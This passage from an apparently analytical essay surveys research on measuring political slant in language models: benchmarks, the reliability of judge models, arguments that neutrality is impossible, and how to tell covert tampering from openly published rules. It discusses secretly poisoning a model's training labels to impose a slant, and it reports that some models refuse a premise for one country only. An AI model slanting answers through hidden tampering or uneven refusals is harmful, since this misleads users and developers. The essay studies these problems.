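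In a later round that summer, respondents rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models, although Grok 4 scored 96 per cent on Anthropic's evaluation. Hall does not say which version of Grok they rated, but both results could be right. A model can write equally good essays for and against the death penalty and still favour abolition when asked for its view. Paired essay requests would not reveal that preference.

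The survey defines neutral as whatever Americans see as unslanted. That standard is sensible for American questions about values, but it would work poorly for the river treaty, and respondents could mistake an unwelcome fact for a slant.

### Stricter and more distant comparisons

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for asymmetry in tone as well as effort in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. When asked to criticise Christianity, GPT-5.5 produced a long list of harms. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique. On their measure of consistent rhetoric, GPT-5.5 scored 38.0 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5 and Grok 4.3 25.2. These scores are much lower than those in Anthropic's tests, even though the models are newer, probably because the standard is stricter and covers 38 rhetorical techniques. GPT-5.5 also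 judged the responses, though the researchers report that other judges ranked the models in the same order.

Training a small Qwen model on about 1,000 prompts raised its score from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent. But somebody had to decide to pair Obama with Reagan and socialism with capitalism. If the evidence is stronger on one side of a pair, equal treatment favours the other side.

*Poli-Bias* (2026), which is closer to a dispute like the one over the treaty, tested whether models judged legally equivalent conduct by different countries the same way. Two Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise of the question for only one of the two countries in 22.3 and 14.2 per cent of pairs, while no other model did so in more than 2.8 per cent. An evaluation that discarded refusals would have missed much of this difference.

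Comparisons across languages, like those of Waight and colleagues, use the answer in another language as the baseline, but the result can depend on the details of the test. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave eight open models a political questionnaire in 14 languages, varying features such as the instructions and the answer format. The language, the wording of the instructions and the answer format all substantially changed the models' apparent politics. A gap between Chinese and English answers is therefore more convincing if it appears under many wordings, as it did in the study by Waight and colleagues.

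Political bias can also be measured without defining a political centre. Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, asked models how they would vote on real parliamentary motions and compared the answers with the parties' votes. The comparison shows which parties a model resembles. The method would be much less informative in a country whose parliament always votes with the government.

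### How reliable are the judges?

Models used to judge political slant can rate balanced text as left-leaning. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three judges gave a left-leaning answer an average of +50.1, a right-leaning one −62.3 and a deliberately balanced one +15.5. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, similarly found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. A developer who trained a model until such judges scored it at zero might push it to the right of where human readers would put the centre.

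How closely model ratings match human ratings depends on the material. The correlation between them was 0.85 in *Framing the Narrative* (2026) but only 0.626 in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), which deliberately selected answers on which the model judges disagreed most.

Experts also disagree about neutrality, even when they use the same written rules. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) had specialists write rules for "approximate neutrality" and trained an automated judge to apply them. Agreement between two experts using the rules was 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.65 when they had to say which way a slanted answer leaned, just under the researchers' own minimum of 0.67. The work comes from Forum AI, which offers independent evaluation and so benefits from the argument that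 companies should not grade themselves. Hall, who co-wrote the paper, made that argument in his essay.

### The case against a neutral baseline

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no method can determine which position is neutral. The centre is itself a political position, as Ceron and colleagues also point out. Saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even the wish to be neutral depends on values such as tolerance, which some doctrines reject. A model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer to a particular user.

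They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. If asked about the treaty, a model could refuse to answer, give only related facts such as the date of signing, present every reasonable view, or give one view and label it as one-sided. Across all its answers, it could treat every user and topic alike or reflect each user's own politics. Its developer could also publish its known leanings. The last option is a market of models with different slants. Each option has a drawback. For example, to present every reasonable view, someone must decide which views are reasonable, and giving them equal space can make a weak claim look respectable.

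This is a strong argument against treating any score as a distance from the truth, but it does not show that all models are equally slanted. Fisher and colleagues themselves accept that neutrality comes in degrees. A chatbot that always calls the treaty a surrender is less neutral than one that explains why people disagree.

### Judging the conduct instead

Judging tampering doesn't require deciding who is right about the treaty. A labeller who secretly flips labels has deceived the developer, even if historians later agree that the treaty was a surrender. Researchers can also measure the effect without a neutral baseline by comparing the poisoned model with a clean copy, as they did in the experiments on company preferences, even if the clean copy has its own slant.

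This reply works well for labellers, contractors and hackers, who have agreed to a developer's rules or broken into its systems, but less well for people who publish on the web. An exile who writes about a massacre, hoping that chatbots will repeat the account, has the same kind of intent as a propagandist and may also hide their name. But the exile may be hiding from the police, and most people would judge the two differently. Fisher and colleagues also say that nobody can fully discern intent, although leaked plans like those of the Social Design Agency come close to revealing it.

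The reply fails when the person imposing the slant has authority over the model. If a company's owner secretly tells labellers to prefer the surrender story, the owner has deceived users but not the developer, so the concealment test has to cover users too. If a government publishes the same instruction as a rule, nobody has concealed anything and the developer is obeying the law. By these tests the rule is policy, not infiltration, no matter how much it slants the answers.

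Publishing a rule lets people choose another model if one is available, but it does not remove the rule's influence. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models swayed people's political decisions even when those people knew about the bias. The availability of other models also differs by country. China's content rules cover chatbots offered to the public, while the American order on "woke AI" covers only what federal agencies buy. Both are open, intentional and official, so they get the same result on the four tests, but an American who dislikes the federal standard can use a chatbot that doesn't follow it.

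Telling them apart also requires asking whether the people subject to a rule can avoid it, challenge it in court or vote out the government that made it. Yadav and colleagues' phrase "legitimate right" raises the same issue. Any answer depends on a view of what makes a government legitimate, which is the kind of political judgement that the tests of concealment and authority were meant to avoid.
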